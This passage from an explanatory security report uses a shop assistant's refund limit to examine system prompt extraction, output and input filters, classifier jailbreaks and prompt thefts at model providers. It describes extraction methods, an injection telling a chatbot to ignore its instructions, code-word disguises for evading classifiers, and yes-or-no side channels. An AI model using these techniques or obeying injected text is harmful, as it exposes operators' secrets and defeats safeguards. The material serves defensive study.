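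More careful wording of the system prompt helps against disguised requests, though unevenly. Sahu and colleagues had a reasoning model rewrite each system prompt with numbered rules, including one that put confidentiality above any request about format. Leaks through the configuration format then fell from 96 to 63 per cent on GPT-4.1-mini and from 61 to 4 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A few combinations of model and format leaked slightly more after the rewrite.

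The shop could also search for a protective suffix by trial and error, as *PSM* does. A language model proposes five suffixes, software tests each one, and the model receives the best one so far before proposing five more. The search minimises leakage under 50 attack messages while keeping the assistant's answers to ordinary questions at about 90 per cent of their original quality or higher. Jawad and Brunel then tested the best suffixes on other attacks. Under the polite requests to GPT-5-mini, a fixed ban reduced the judged success rate from 54 to 40 per cent, and the *PSM* suffix reduced it to 13 per cent, the highest rate for any *PSM* suffix in their tests. The quality of ordinary answers, measured by similarity to reference answers, hardly fell on any model.

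The suffix needs only API access and adds little cost to each reply, but ten rounds of search require about 2,500 attack messages for each system prompt, plus the ordinary questions. The paper doesn't guarantee protection against unfamiliar kinds of attack, and it leaves multi-turn conversations for later work.

Other defences check the reply. A basic output filter blocks any reply that contains five consecutive words of the system prompt. On GPT-4.1-mini, this filter reduced judged leaks from 59 to 3 per cent under one set of attacks. When Jawad and Brunel added a request to answer in another language, it reduced judged leaks only from 59 to 48 per cent.

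*PromptKeeper* replaces word matching with a statistical test. It calculates the average probability the model assigned to the tokens in its reply, given the system prompt. The operator has already recorded typical values for replies written with and without the prompt. *PromptKeeper* compares how well the new value fits each group, and treats the reply as a leak unless there is strong enough evidence that it was written without the prompt. Jiang and colleagues set the threshold so that, if their estimates are right, about 5 per cent of leaking replies pass.

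The software then has to return something, and even a refusal can leak information. If the shop's filter blocked only replies that revealed the refund limit, a customer could get the assistant to state various amounts and notice which one was blocked. *PromptKeeper* therefore generates a new reply from a dummy prompt of similar length, so that the customer sees an ordinary answer either way. On Llama 3.1 8B, similarity under direct attacks fell from 91.0 to 73.1, about the same as with no system prompt. Against output2prompt, it fell from 90.9 to 85.0, where the floor is 83.0. This is the only defence described here with a measured effect on inference from ordinary replies.

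Studies disagree about how much *PromptKeeper* worsens the model's replies. Jiang and colleagues found that the model still followed its system prompt well. Yang and colleagues tested the defence with about 5,000 ordinary questions and got much worse answers. On Llama 2, the answers scored 3.99 out of 10 for quality, compared with more than 7 with protective instructions. They explain that harmless replies in realistic applications vary more than *PromptKeeper* assumes, so the software replaces many of them by mistake. The method also requires the probability of every token in the reply, which a shop that rents its model may not be able to get.

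*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents the last defence, AdvGuard, which checks the questions. A classifier first scores each message by itself. AdvGuard then links each message to the most similar earlier one in the same session, if the two are similar enough. An attacker who keeps rewording a request builds up a cluster of linked messages. Once a cluster reaches 30 messages, AdvGuard uses a statistical test and a small neural network to determine whether to block the session.

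AdvGuard caught 91 to 100 per cent of attack messages and wrongly flagged at most 3.4 per cent of harmless ones, adding an average delay of 33 milliseconds per message. In live attacks on four open models, it cut the rate of exact system prompt recovery from 73–95 per cent to 1 per cent or less. False alarms could still be a problem where attacks are rarer than in the main tests, in which one message in ten was an attack. If only one in a thousand of the shop's messages were an attack, a false alarm rate of 3.4 per cent would flag about 34 harmless messages for each attack.

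Nayan and colleagues used only English prompts, excluded attackers who spread their messages over several accounts, and didn't test output2prompt, whose four requests look like those of a curious customer. An attacker who succeeds at the first attempt leaves no cluster, so detection then depends entirely on the first classifier.

### What a failed extraction shows

Suppose a hired tester asks the shop's assistant for its instructions ten times, using the same request, and it refuses every time. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, all ten would still fail 35 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent confidence, the tester can rule out only a chance of success above about 26 per cent. Even that limit applies only to this request, with the current model and system prompt. In the tests by Sahu and colleagues, all 46 prompts had withstood direct requests before the disguised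 ones began.

A failed extraction attempt can have several causes that look the same to a tester who sees only the chat. The model may have declined, an output filter may have removed its answer, or software like *PromptKeeper* may have substituted a harmless reply. The application may also have no system prompt. Or the tester may have succeeded without noticing, if the reply paraphrased the prompt and the scoring method checked only for exact wording.

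The ten refusals are still useful for comparison. If the same request worked in eight of ten attempts before the shop changed its prompt and in none afterwards, the change probably made that request less effective. But a competitor can still ask the assistant what it does and collect 64 answers without mentioning its instructions.

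## What changes once the system prompt is known or editable?

At the kitchen shop, the customer doesn't know what the system prompt contains, the analyst can read it in the chat logs, and the engineer can rewrite it. By reading the prompt, a tester can learn which rules the shop gave the model, and then find out which of them affect its responses by rewriting the prompt.

### The refund limit from three positions

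Suppose a hired tester starts as an ordinary customer and asks for a 60-euro refund on a cracked kettle. The assistant offers 50 euros and passes the rest to staff. The tester can't tell whether the 50-euro figure came from the system prompt, from a policy document that the search added to the context, or from the model picking a cautious round number.

The shop then shows the tester the prompt, which tells the assistant to promise at most 50 euros. The tester can now aim every further attempt at that sentence. But the prompt doesn't reveal whether the payment system also checks the amount. To find out, the tester has to read the payment code or claim a refund on a test order. A line-by-line search for matching checks might produce this list:

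| Rule | In the prompt | Check in code | What a misled model could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss only the shop's business | Yes | Input filter, for some messages | An off-topic chat at the shop's expense |
| Promise at most 50 euros | Yes | None | Refunds of any size |
| Keep card numbers out of replies | No | Output filter | Little, unless the filter misses a number |

The refund rule is the dangerous one here, because it exists only as text.

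With write access, the tester can delete the refund sentence from a test copy of the assistant and ask for 400 euros. If the assistant promises 400 and the payment system sends the money, the sentence was the shop's only protection. If the payment system blocks the transfer, the code enforces the limit. If the assistant still offers 50, the figure probably appears elsewhere, perhaps in the returns policy.

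Deleting an instruction in the system prompt is more informative than trying to persuade the model to ignore it. A tester who fails to persuade the model has learned little about what a more skilful attacker could do. Deleting the instruction simulates an attack that has already succeeded, so the tester sees how much damage would follow.

### Removing one rule at a time

A tester can use the same method to measure each rule's contribution. They send a fixed set of messages to the assistant with its full prompt, remove one rule, and send the messages again. If *F*(*R*) is the share of attempts in which the assistant promises too much under the set of rules *R*, the contribution of rule *i* is *F*(*R* without *i*) − *F*(*R*). For example, if the assistant promises too much in 4 of 100 attempts with the full prompt and in 70 of 100 without the refund sentence, that sentence prevents 66 failures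 per 100 attempts.

Small differences are harder to measure. If removing a rule about politeness raised the count from 4 to 7, chance could easily explain the increase, because the 95 per cent margin of error on that difference is about 6 points either way. The tester would need roughly 450 attempts with each version to distinguish a three-point gap from chance.

Rules can also overlap. Suppose a second sentence says that staff decide on every refund above 50 euros. Removing either sentence alone might change nothing, because the other still covers the case. A tester could then wrongly conclude that both are useless. Testing every combination would reveal the overlap, but ten rules have 1,024 combinations, while removing one rule at a time requires only 11 versions. Grouping the rules by subject and removing each group together takes fewer tests than trying every combination.

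*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar interaction between two parts of ExtraHerO, the program it introduces for extracting system prompts. Adding either part alone to a simpler version lowered the score from 17.1 to 13.6 or 14.3, but adding both raised it to 21.5. Testing each part separately would therefore have missed their combined benefit.

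An outsider can't edit the shop's prompt but can write their own, either through the provider's API or in a custom-assistant builder, where the user supplies the instructions and the platform supplies everything else. If they have extracted the shop's prompt, they can paste it into their own assistant on the same model and practise attacks there without the shop noticing. According to Li and colleagues, the attacker's ultimate goal is to use the extracted text as a stand-in for the real prompt. The copy lacks the shop's filters, documents and payment checks, so an attack that works on it may still fail on the shop's website.

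### How much does an extracted prompt help an attacker?

Zheng and colleagues describe prompt extraction as the reconnaissance stage of a longer attack. A recovered prompt reveals when the model refuses, which exceptions it makes and how its tools are set up, and an attacker can use this to plan a jailbreak or misuse a tool. Li and colleagues tried to measure how much a recovered prompt helps an attacker.

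The researchers first argued that earlier studies had made extraction too easy, because the prompts were short and the attacker could see the model's whole reply. They collected 150 system prompts, from simple personas of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of more than 4,000, and ran them on GPT-4o. An older attack recovered less of the prompts as they became longer and more structured. It also recovered less when software removed the model's reasoning and tool requests, leaving only the final answer.

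ExtraHerO starts from a blank template of a typical system prompt, with spaces for the role, workflow, output format and tools. One component sends the application a question. Another compares the reply with the template and identifies what is still missing, which determines the next question. ExtraHerO works through the template section by section and stops when new replies add little.

The researchers also distrusted the usual word-overlap scores, one of which gave 84 out of 100 to a version that reversed the real prompt's meaning. Their measure, structural keyword matching, uses a language model to list the names, tools, technical terms and constraints in the real prompt, then calculates the share that appears in the extracted one. ExtraHerO recovered 31 per cent of these keywords on average.

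Their third measure, adversarial utility, is the success rate of a later attack that uses the extracted prompt, minus the success rate without it. For the chatbots, the later attack was a prompt injection meant to make the model print a fixed, harmless sentence. The researchers compared ExtraHerO with a direct request and four other methods. Three of these, output2prompt, PRSA and T-GPS, reconstruct the prompt from ordinary replies. The fourth, RememberTheStart, relies on a model's tendency to continue text it is given.

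| Extraction method | Keywords recovered (%) | Later attack succeeded (%) | Adversarial utility (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extracted prompt | – | 13.3 | – |
| output2prompt | 0.3 | 40.7 | 27.3 |
| PRSA | 4.8 | 52.7 | 39.3 |
| Direct request | 16.5 | 54.0 | 40.7 |
| RememberTheStart | 20.0 | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| T-GPS | 10.4 | 70.7 | 57.3 |
| ExtraHerO | 30.9 | 76.7 | 63.3 |

ExtraHerO's adversarial utility is 63 points by the researchers' definition. The 6 per cent in their abstract is ExtraHerO's lead over T-GPS. They write that the worst method improved the attack by 6.67 per cent, but their table shows an improvement of 27 points.

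The wording of the attack changed along with knowledge of the prompt, so the 63 points can't be attributed to that knowledge alone. Without an extracted prompt, the injection told the chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions and print the sentence. With one, it asked the chatbot to print the sentence to confirm that it had received the text that followed, which was the extracted prompt. A model might agree to confirm receipt of almost any text. The results for output2prompt suggest this, since the success rate tripled even though its reconstructions contained almost none of the keywords. The researchers could have separated the two effects by testing the second wording with no prompt after it and with the prompt of an unrelated application, but they report neither test.

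Comparing the extraction methods with one another is fairer, because all six used the second wording. The attack succeeded 41 per cent of the time with output2prompt's text and 77 per cent with ExtraHerO's, so the content of the extracted prompt seems to matter. But recovering more keywords did not always help the attack more. T-GPS recovered about half as many as RememberTheStart, and its text helped slightly more.

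Li and colleagues also tested six agents that operate a phone, a web browser or a PC through the screen. They placed visible text on a malicious web page to try to make each agent abandon its task. A language model searched the extracted prompt for the action that would end the task, and the injected text then named that action. Knowing the prompt is more clearly useful here, because the attacker needs the action's exact name and the prompt contains it. They report an average improvement of 30.5 per cent over earlier extraction methods, although the attack did worse on one agent, BrowserUse.

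In a separate test, a sentence forbidding disclosure reduced ExtraHerO's keyword score on chatbots from 49.9 to 14.6, but semantic similarity fell only from 81 to 73. The researchers hadn't adapted any of the attacks to get around the ban. All the chatbot results come from GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. Getting a model to print a harmless sentence also doesn't show that it would break a refund limit.

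*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) reports a related comparison on a much smaller scale. The attacker either knew or didn't know the names of the user and the model, and worded the injection accordingly. Correct names raised the success rate by 4.1 per cent, while wrong guesses lowered it slightly. A name contains far less information than a whole prompt, so this result neither confirms nor contradicts the 63 points.

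### Is disclosure itself a vulnerability?

Li and colleagues call the system prompt critical intellectual property because someone who copies it can reproduce a service at almost no cost. In its 2025 entry on system prompt leakage, OWASP advises against treating the prompt as a secret, and Anthropic and xAI have published system prompts of their own.

The two sides have different businesses in mind. Anthropic loses little by publishing a prompt, because a competitor still doesn't have the model. A small company that rents the same model as everyone else may have put months of work into its instructions, and it could lose customers if a competitor copied them. That is a real loss, but a different kind of harm from a customer getting a 400-euro refund.

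To assess the security risk, it helps to ask what would happen if the shop published each sentence of the prompt on its website. A sentence saying that the assistant helps with orders would do no harm. Publishing the 50-euro limit would cost the shop some money even if the payment system enforced it, because more customers would ask for exactly 50 euros. If nothing enforced the limit, publishing it would draw attention to an existing weakness. A password for the order database would be a vulnerability in itself, and the shop would have to change the password as well as delete it from the prompt.

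One argument for secrecy is that it slows attackers down. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026), a post for Akamai, reports that attackers increasingly map an application's logic, tool descriptions and safeguards before they attack, so defenders need to detect this probing early. Akamai sells a firewall for AI applications and has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Still, a customer who has to ask 30 strange questions to learn what the system prompt says is easier to notice than one who has already read it on a website.

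The delay may be short, though, since most of the public applications that Yang and colleagues tested revealed their prompts when asked. Output2prompt also weakens the case for relying on secrecy, because it reconstructs a prompt from replies to ordinary questions. Its text added 27 points to the success of the later attack. Hiding the exact prompt wouldn't have prevented that gain, whether it came from the reconstructed text or from the new wording of the injection.

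OWASP ranked system prompt leakage seventh on its 2025 list. The 2026 list has no entry by that name and instead has "hidden context exposure" in eighth place, according to SC Media, a trade publication. Meiri nevertheless counts hidden context exposure among the risks that have become more prominent as applications carry out multi-step tasks instead of only generating text.

The wider name suits a context that also holds tool descriptions and retrieved documents, but a single judgment about disclosure is less likely to fit everything it covers. At the shop, one request to the model may contain a harmless description of the assistant's role, an internal note on suspicious claims and a customer's address. The shop can't judge how serious a leak is if a tester reports only that "hidden context leaked".

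### Leaks that involve no attack on the model

The shop's code sends the system prompt to the provider with every request. Anyone who can read those requests along the way gets the prompt word for word, together with the customer's message and any documents the search has added. They don't have to ask the model anything, and no filter at the shop can stop them.

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports a test of how often this happens. Between July and November 2026, HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, and his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each with its own web links and fake secrets. These canaries differed from the strings that a tester looks for in a chatbot's replies. Some were working keys to empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts, so any attempt to use one showed that somebody had read the prompt containing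 it. The team could trace each attempt to the exact prompt, model and privacy setting (KBY Technologies, *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*).

Moore's team found attackers stealing data from three companies that host models, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, attackers took every request the team sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tried some of the keys within hours. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, which suggests to Dragos that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same companies were handling real customers' requests at the time, and that Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly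 copied those too.

In the other two thefts, some of the stolen requests carried a "zero data retention" setting, which is supposed to mean that the provider doesn't routinely store prompts and replies after processing them. This setting can't stop an intruder from copying a request while the provider is processing it.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace where sellers compete to run models at the lowest price, some sellers turned on logging and collected the prompts they handled. KBY Technologies describes a person on a home connection in France who took passwords from two of the prompts and typed them in by hand. The team also traced about two thousand routes that requests take between companies and found several hundred that included a system it couldn't identify. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) adds that, according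 to Dragos, every company on such a route can see the entire prompt and the reply. A company could also alter a request before passing it on, which would give it write access to the shop's prompt, but the reported cases involve only reading.

The team also found that an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. An opened link is weaker evidence than a used key, because security software often opens links automatically. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, gave that explanation for its own systems, which had extracted links from some requests and visited some of them. It has switched off the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed, and says it found no sign that prompts or replies reached third parties.

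Automatic scanning doesn't explain everything. In the unnamed laboratory's case, somebody posted a planted link in a workplace chat 24 days after the team had sent it, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers through a single API, describes its response in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It removed three providers and notified customers who might have been affected. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 of the entry points it uses to reach models, in some cases only as a precaution. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether the three removed providers are the three that attackers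 broke into.

Several providers disclosed incidents of their own that month. At Together AI, an AI coding agent published a credential by mistake, and an intruder used it to download stored samples of customers' prompts. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that the samples included five of the researchers' decoys. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that an intruder could have observed requests on one of the company's servers, including confidential-mode requests. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes an incident at Fireworks AI that exposed conversations from Notion AI, another company's product.

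Moore's experiment can't show how likely any given prompt is to leak, because the team chose which services to test. The three thefts are also a minimum, because a thief who reads a prompt but never tries the bait AWS key goes undetected, and someone who wanted only the shop's instructions would have no reason to try it.

Dragos recommends that developers plant canary credentials in their own prompts and treat any use of one as an incident. It also advises them to choose their providers directly and avoid reseller marketplaces. If the shop put a canary key in its system prompt, an alarm wouldn't show whether a customer had extracted the prompt through the chat or somebody had copied it at a provider. The shop could narrow this down by using a different key for each provider and another in a test assistant that no customer can reach.

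## What do input and output filters hide and reveal?

The kitchen shop can show a hired tester the whole system prompt, but the tester's messages still pass through an input filter, and the assistant's replies pass through an output filter. When a filter stops an attack, the tester doesn't find out how the model would have responded. But both the tester and a real attacker may learn something about the filter.

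### Rules, classifiers and judges

A keyword rule compares text with a fixed list or pattern. The shop could use one to catch card numbers, which are long strings of digits in a known format. Rules run quickly and need little computing power, and an engineer can see why one blocked a message. According to FINOS's *User/app/model firewalling/filtering*, guidance from an association for open-source software in finance, rules are easy to apply to email addresses, web domains and company names, but not to people's names, foul language or prompt injections.

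A trained classifier is a model trained on examples labelled as allowed or forbidden. It gives each text a score, often between 0 and 1, and the filter blocks anything that reaches a chosen threshold. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions to decide whether a text breaks the rules. The shop could set one up in an afternoon but would pay for an extra model call with every message. The judge also reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to mislead it as they would the assistant.

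Studies disagree about whether a classifier trained as a filter stops more attacks than a general model given a prompt. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) compared ShieldGemma, a classifier that Google trained from its Gemma 2 model, with plain Gemma 2 given instructions and a few examples. With both set to refuse 15 per cent of harmless requests, the prompted model stopped more attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that Anthropic's trained classifiers stopped more attacks than three prompted versions of a larger model, and cost less to run. The difference may lie in the training data, since ShieldGemma covers harmful content in general and Anthropic's classifiers in that comparison covered only chemical weapons.

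FINOS advises developers to filter wherever information crosses a boundary, including where documents enter the search system. The shop could spend several minutes checking a supplier's warranty sheet at upload, but a customer won't wait that long for an answer. Checking the sheet later is also harder because the search system stores it as embeddings, which people can't easily inspect.

The provider of a rented model may also run its own filters. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5's safeguards check everything the model reads, including files, search results and connected tools. If the shop used that model, a sentence in a supplier's warranty sheet could get a customer's innocent question about kettles blocked, and the customer could not tell why.

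### Two thresholds

McKenzie and colleagues describe the arrangement with a short formula. Let *I*(*x*) be the input filter's score for a message *x*, *M*(*x*) the model's reply, and *O*(*M*(*x*)) the output filter's score for that reply. With thresholds *a* and *b*, the application returns the reply only if

*I*(*x*) < *a* and *O*(*M*(*x*)) < *b*.

Otherwise it returns nothing, or a standard apology. Lowering either threshold stops more attacks and also more harmless conversations.

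Two filters together can block more harmless conversations than one. If each wrongly blocks 1 per cent of them, and their mistakes are independent, the share that gets through both is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01 per cent. The shop would then turn away 199 of every 10,000 innocent customers, compared with 100 for a single filter. If both filters wrongly blocked the same conversations, the total would stay at 1 per cent.

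Two filters that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a hundred if their mistakes were independent. They are likely to miss more, because a disguise that gets past one text classifier often gets past another. Adding a second filter still helped in Anthropic's tests. Sharma and colleagues used a sample of prompts from people paid to attack the system. About 14 per cent of these attacks succeeded against the model's safety training alone, 2 per cent with an input classifier added, and 0.5 per cent with both classifiers.

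### What can a tester learn from a block?

When a filter blocks a message, developers can show the user an error that identifies the filter, a general apology, or an ordinary-looking reply substituted by another process.

Microsoft's service for running OpenAI models filters both prompts and replies, as *Work with OpenAI content filtering in a .NET app* explains. An unsafe prompt produces an error, while the API reports a block on the reply as the reason the text ended, so a developer can tell which one was blocked. Anthropic gives more detail in its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*. When one of its classifiers declines a request, the response contains a special code and usually names a policy area, such as biology or cybersecurity. The developer can also see whether the block came before the reply began or partway through it.

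McKenzie and colleagues classify an attacker's access to such a pipeline along two axes. One axis, separability, is how far the attacker can examine each component on its own.

| Separability | What the attacker can do | What a block shows |
|---|---|---|
| Inseparable | Send messages to the whole application | Something stopped the message |
| Semi-separable | Send messages to the whole application and see which component blocked them | Which component acted, but nothing about the later ones |
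| Separable | Send text to each component directly | How that component judges the text, whatever the others do |

Opacity is whether the attacker has black-box or white-box access to a component. With black-box access to a filter, an attacker sees only whether it passes or blocks a text, although some testers also get a numerical score that distinguishes a narrowly blocked text from a clearly blocked one. A customer who receives the same apology from every part of the shop's assistant can't tell which part refused, and so has inseparable black-box access. If the input filter has its own apology, the customer can tell when that filter refused, and the access becomes semi-separable.

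A block at the input hides more than a block at the output. In the formula, if *I*(*x*) reaches *a*, the application never computes *M*(*x*), so the output filter has nothing to score. Suppose a tester sends the shop's assistant 100 attacks. The input filter stops 90, the model refuses eight of the remaining ten, and the output filter stops the last two replies. All 100 attacks failed, but the output filter stopped only two replies, far too few to judge it by, and the ten messages that got past the input filter probably weren't typical. If somebody later finds a disguise that the input filter misses, the shop will have little idea whether its other defences would stop the attack.

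McKenzie and colleagues got harmful answers to 71 per cent of their most dangerous test requests when they had black-box access and could see which stage blocked a request. An attack developed entirely on a stand-in pipeline succeeded on 33 per cent. Older attacks succeeded on none, so a tester who used only the older attacks would have found no failures in the same pipeline.

A developer can make it harder to tell which component acted by returning the same message for all of them. The timing has to match as well, because an input filter normally blocks a request sooner than an output filter that waits for the complete reply. But honest customers then no longer learn what to rephrase.

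Some blocks also change which model answers later requests. A developer can have Anthropic's API pass a declined request to another Claude model, and for about an hour, further requests in that conversation may go straight to the substitute. A tester who continues the same conversation could therefore be attacking the wrong model. The API response includes the name of the model that produced it, but an application built on the API may not display that name.

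### Replies weakened in secret

A user can't learn anything from a block they don't notice. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it openly passed flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. For requests about building advanced AI models, it made Fable 5's own answers less useful without telling the user. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company disclosed the practice in a 319-page document and expected it to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. AI researchers protested, and a day after the release Anthropic agreed to make the measure visible.

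*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic gives its security reason for the secrecy. The company said that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. It could target invisible ones more narrowly and release them sooner, with very few false positives. Anthropic now calls that the wrong trade-off.

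Secrecy also makes outside measurements unreliable. A researcher who tested Fable 5's skill at building AI training systems on its first day might have recorded weakened answers as the model's best work. The figure of 0.03 per cent of traffic understates this risk, because such a researcher's requests would be affected much more often than other people's.

### How well do Anthropic's classifiers work?

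Anthropic has published unusually detailed evidence about its Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain language that allows, for example, explaining the properties of household chemicals but not giving instructions for purifying restricted ones. A language model writes training examples from these rules, and software translates and rewords them to make more. In the 2025 system, an input classifier checked the prompt, and an output classifier scored the reply at every token and stopped it once the score crossed a threshold.

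Sharma and colleagues focused mainly on universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. They invited 405 people to look for one, offered up to $15,000 per report, and estimated that 183 participated actively. These participants spent roughly 4,700 hours on the task (plausibly between about 3,200 and 7,400). They submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model.

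That prototype refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which would be intolerable in a product. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. The paper's thousands of hours of human testing were on the prototype. The paper tested the later version with automated attacks, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreak success fell from 86 to 4.4 per cent.

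Anthropic also invited the public to attack a version of the classifiers. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four participants got harmful answers to all eight target questions, and one of them had a fully universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traced the remaining weaknesses partly to filtering inputs and outputs separately. An attacker could scatter a harmful request among harmless material so that the input classifier missed it. They could also have the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that the reply looked innocent to an output classifier that had no access to the question. Such disguises can make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from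 74 to 32 per cent under one disguise but only to 49 per cent under another, so a better disguise might preserve more of the model's capability.

The researchers replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the question. This worked better but cost 50 per cent more. To save money, they put a smaller classifier in front of it that passed on only the exchanges it flagged. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that costs almost nothing, because it reads activations the main model has already computed, and passes on about 5.5 per cent of traffic. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the second classifier's. The probe and a text classifier share fewer mistakes than two text classifiers do, which helps to explain why the combination works well.

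| System | Attempts by testers | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

A serious weakness here means an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gave. The 3.5 in the last row is relative to the older filters. Anthropic puts the added cost at about 1 per cent of the cost of running the model itself.

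The last system withstood 1,736 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak. The improvement is real but probably smaller than it appears from the headline figures. Anthropic's summary reports an 87 per cent drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper to 0.05 per cent. The drop is about a third when measured against the researchers' own rebuilt version of the older design, in the first row. The count of weaknesses is also small. At the first row's rate, testers would have found about four in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none by chance about 12 per cent of the time. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, with considerable effort and automated tools.

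Fable 5's classifiers, which Anthropic introduced in June 2026, cover many more topics, including most of biology and chemistry. On average, they intervened in less than 5 per cent of sessions, which isn't directly comparable with 0.05 per cent of queries, but users noticed the difference. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger a switch to the weaker model. In August, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85 per cent, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

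Before the release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Somebody then found a jailbreak technique serious enough to prompt US export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure covers one known technique, so it can't be used to predict how well the classifier will block new ones.

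### Watching many requests at once

In February 2026, Davies and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI Security Institute, reported that they had got past classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI knowing only whether each message was flagged. This took 660,000 to 800,000 queries per system. They attacked the classifiers Anthropic had in place on 27 November 2025. The trial of the probe-based system on real traffic began on 1 December, so they probably faced an earlier version.

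A filter that judges each exchange alone treats the 500,000th attempt like the first. Davies and colleagues recommend monitoring requests in batches, because their search set off many flags. They used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and they expect an ordinary account would have lost access.

This kind of monitoring is easiest to justify when false alarms are rare. At a rate of 0.05 per cent, someone who sends 1,000 harmless messages would trigger half a flag on average, so an account with several hundred flags stands out. But false alarms aren't spread evenly across users. A toxicologist may trigger the same classifier every day, and a company that suspends accounts after a fixed number of flags would suspend some toxicologists for doing their jobs.

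An attacker can spread the search over many accounts, so the company has to recognise that messages from different accounts belong together. AdvGuard, which links similar messages within a session, doesn't cover that case. Monitoring also works best while the search is under way, because once an attacker has found an attack that doesn't set off the filter, they can give it to someone whose account has no suspicious history.

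A provider can only review past requests if it stores them. Anthropic now stores all traffic to Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that extend over many requests. It says it doesn't use the data for training and logs every time a person reads it. Still, the thefts that Dragos uncovered and the leak of stored prompts at Together AI show why some customers would rather their provider kept nothing. Anthropic also tries to make large-scale probing more expensive. It charges for requests that its classifiers decline before the model produces any output in three policy areas, including biology, where it measures few false positives.

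### Secrets that leak through the filter

A filter that recognises a secret, such as a refund limit or a sentence in the shop's notes on suspicious claims, can let a customer confirm a guess at it. The risk is greater if the filter reacts to short passages, because the customer can then check the guess a few words at a time.

In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti and colleagues (2023) examined how filters that stop a model from reproducing its training data can leak that data. Such a filter has to compare each reply with the training data, so a blocked reply reveals that the text was there. They showed that an attacker could recover private keys from the training data through the filter, even if the model hadn't memorised them.

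Even an application that returns only one of two words can reveal a secret in the model's context, one yes-or-no answer at a time, according to *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), an analysis for the security company NCC Group. If a secret has 1,000 equally likely values, an attacker can identify it with ten answers if each one halves the possibilities. The model may invent answers, but the attacker can ask again in different words. The analysis concludes that filters and watchdog models are useful extra layers but not adequate as the main defence, and that developers should keep a model away from anything they wouldn't entrust to an attacker.

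### Words already on the screen

Many assistants stream their replies, displaying each piece of text as soon as the model produces it. If an output filter needs the complete reply, the application must either make the customer wait or show them unchecked text. FINOS describes a compromise in which the application streams the reply while checking it, then deletes it from the screen if the filter flags it. By then, the customer may already have read a card number in the reply.

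By default, Amazon's cloud service holds back each portion of a streamed reply until the filter has checked it, which slows the stream slightly, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. Customers can instead choose asynchronous checking, which sends the text without waiting for the filter. When Microsoft (2023) introduced a similar feature, it warned that users might see some harmful content before the filter's signal arrived, and it limited the feature to approved customers.

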